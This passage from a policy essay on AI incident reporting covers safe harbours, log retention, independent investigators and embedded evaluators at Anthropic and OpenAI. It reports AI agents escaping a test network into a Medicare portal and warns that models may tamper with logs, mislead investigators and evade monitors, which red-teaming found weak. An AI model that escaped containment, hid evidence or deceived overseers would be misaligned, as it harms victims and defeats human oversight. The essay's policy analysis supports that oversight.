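Aviation limited the protection, for instance to mistakes that pilots report within ten days. A similar rule for AI could bar officials from using a company's report against it but let them use logs, witnesses and other evidence they found independently. Victims could still sue. With a ten-day limit, OpenAI would have had until 22 August to report the Medicare break-in and keep the protection. An early proposal, IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, paired safe harbours with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting, which would keep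 companies from filing empty reports just to get the protection.

GovAI recommends only a trial programme, and that caution seems right. Aviation reporting protects individual pilots from a fine or a suspended licence, but no single agency can shield an AI developer from the investors, foreign regulators and lawsuits it may fear.

### Logs and independent investigators

Wei and Heim note that companies sometimes keep fewer records when they expect to end up in court. A wider duty to report could therefore leave investigators with less evidence unless the law also requires developers to keep specific records. Storage is a weak excuse for companies of this size not to keep logs, since two billion runs would fill only about two petabytes if each left a megabyte of text. Privacy is a better objection when the logs include customers' data, but the 2026 break-ins that came to light in training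 and testing mostly involved the companies' own tasks.

Models may also interfere with the evidence. In October 2026 METR warned that AI systems could cover up misbehaviour, and said companies should protect their monitoring tools as critical security infrastructure. Matias and Zhang add that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, can give the model an incentive to mislead investigators. Logs should therefore be stored where the model can't change them. Better attribution, GovAI's fourth recommendation, would help victims. Hugging Face, for example, disclosed an attack by an AI agent before the public learned whose agent it was.

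Somebody independent then has to read the logs. Neither the EU's rules nor those of the three American states require an outside investigation. Arnold and Llerena list what the public still did not know after OpenAI's first account, including how hard the test network had been to escape, what instructions the agents had received and whether earlier incidents should have alerted the company. A developer can answer such questions itself, but it has a stake in the answers.

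The NTSB, which has no power to regulate, is the usual model. An AI equivalent would struggle to hire, since most people with the right skills work for developers or have friends who do. It would also need access to closely guarded company secrets. Limiting investigations to perhaps 30 a year, as in the example above, would ease both problems.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

Some developers have begun to let outsiders work alongside their staff. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators' role includes reporting incidents, and Amodei cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started. The six METR staff have company equipment, workspace and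 internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, but Anthropic can require redactions. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help rival developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, so readers know that evidence is missing, but they have to take METR's word for what it showed.

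OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on 16 November, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than the promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that the terms fall short. The four are

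- METR, which will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run,
- Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers and, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), will have six people there for four months,
- Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that will review OpenAI's alignment tests, and
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models and will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

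Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* details the pilot's terms, and the table compares them with METR's terms at Anthropic and with ordinary bank supervision.

| Question | Federal Reserve bank examiners | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
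|---|---|---|---|
| What can they see? | The bank's books and records, by legal right | Roughly what an employee can see | A handful of models, selected tests and many past transcripts, with OpenAI deciding on further requests |
| What can they publish? | Usually nothing | Their conclusions, subject to redactions | Findings on released models only, subject to redactions |
| What can they compel? | Their agency can issue orders and fines | Nothing | Nothing |
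| Who can end the access? | Not the bank | Anthropic | It ends after six weeks, with a longer assessment planned |

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it isn't, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those people. Funding is another concern, since Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, whereas Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better.

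These criticisms are mostly right about authority, but Silicon Valley Bank's examiners had plenty of authority and still acted too late. AI evaluators also don't risk causing a bank run, so they can publish their findings quickly and let others apply pressure. Bank examiners lack this option, and redactions make it less effective for METR.

Evaluators may also protect their earlier judgements, as Boot and Thakor's model predicts for bank supervisors. An evaluator that has approved a company's monitoring will look bad if an incident shows the monitoring failed. Bank regulators partly avoid this when state and federal examiners take turns, and AI companies could rotate their evaluators too.

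The bigger gap for incident reporting is in whom an evaluator can tell. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and can take disagreements to that committee or to executives. Its published terms name no government body and prevent it from publishing results on internal-only models, such as the one that entered the Medicare portal. If a Transluce researcher had found that break-in in the old transcripts, OpenAI's board could have learned of it much sooner, but Services Australia would still have depended on OpenAI to tell it. Governments could fix this by requiring that evaluators have the right to notify the victim and the receiving body directly.

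### Where the comparison with official systems is weak

Most of the evidence so far comes from doctors, sailors and officials reporting dangers they had not caused. An AI developer reports on its own product, and a candid account may help its competitors. Banks are the closest match, but examiners can inspect them directly. Measures that worked for hospitals may therefore work less well for AI developers, especially if they relied on goodwill.

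Legal liability is a second difference between public health and AI reporting. Doctors in Wuhan feared a reprimand or the police. A large AI developer has lawyers to read every definition and may save a lot by interpreting it narrowly, so vague wording will probably do more harm in AI than in public health.

AI developers have a great advantage over public health officials because they can search records of past activity. Nobody can go back and test every patient who coughed in Wuhan in December 2019, but OpenAI could look through old runs and find a break-in from June. Current rules discourage these searches, because a company that finds old incidents has to explain why it is reporting them late, while a company that doesn't search appears to have a clean record. Lawmakers could require searches at fixed intervals and whenever another developer reports a new kind of incident. They could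 also treat incidents found this way more leniently than those a company knew about and kept quiet.

A developer can also avoid knowledge of an incident by not looking for it. Seismometers around the Pacific register an earthquake whatever Chile's navy does, but nobody else records what happens inside a developer's training runs. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a duty to report begins only with a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments, companies gain by doing fewer or weaker ones. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, METR reported in October 2026 that two outside researchers had found several new weaknesses in three weeks of tests. When they began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs. The Medicare break-in happened during a training task, so the lack of monitoring may explain much of the 54-day delay.

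Tests like these could be used routinely to measure how many incidents a developer misses. Suppose evaluators plant 100 staged incidents in a company's runs and its monitors flag 60. If the company reported 12 real incidents over the same period, the true number was probably closer to 20. That estimate would be too low if real incidents are harder to spot than staged ones, which is likely when a model is trying to hide. Even so, it would let a regulator distinguish a company with few incidents from one with poor monitoring, which is not possible under any current reporting rule.
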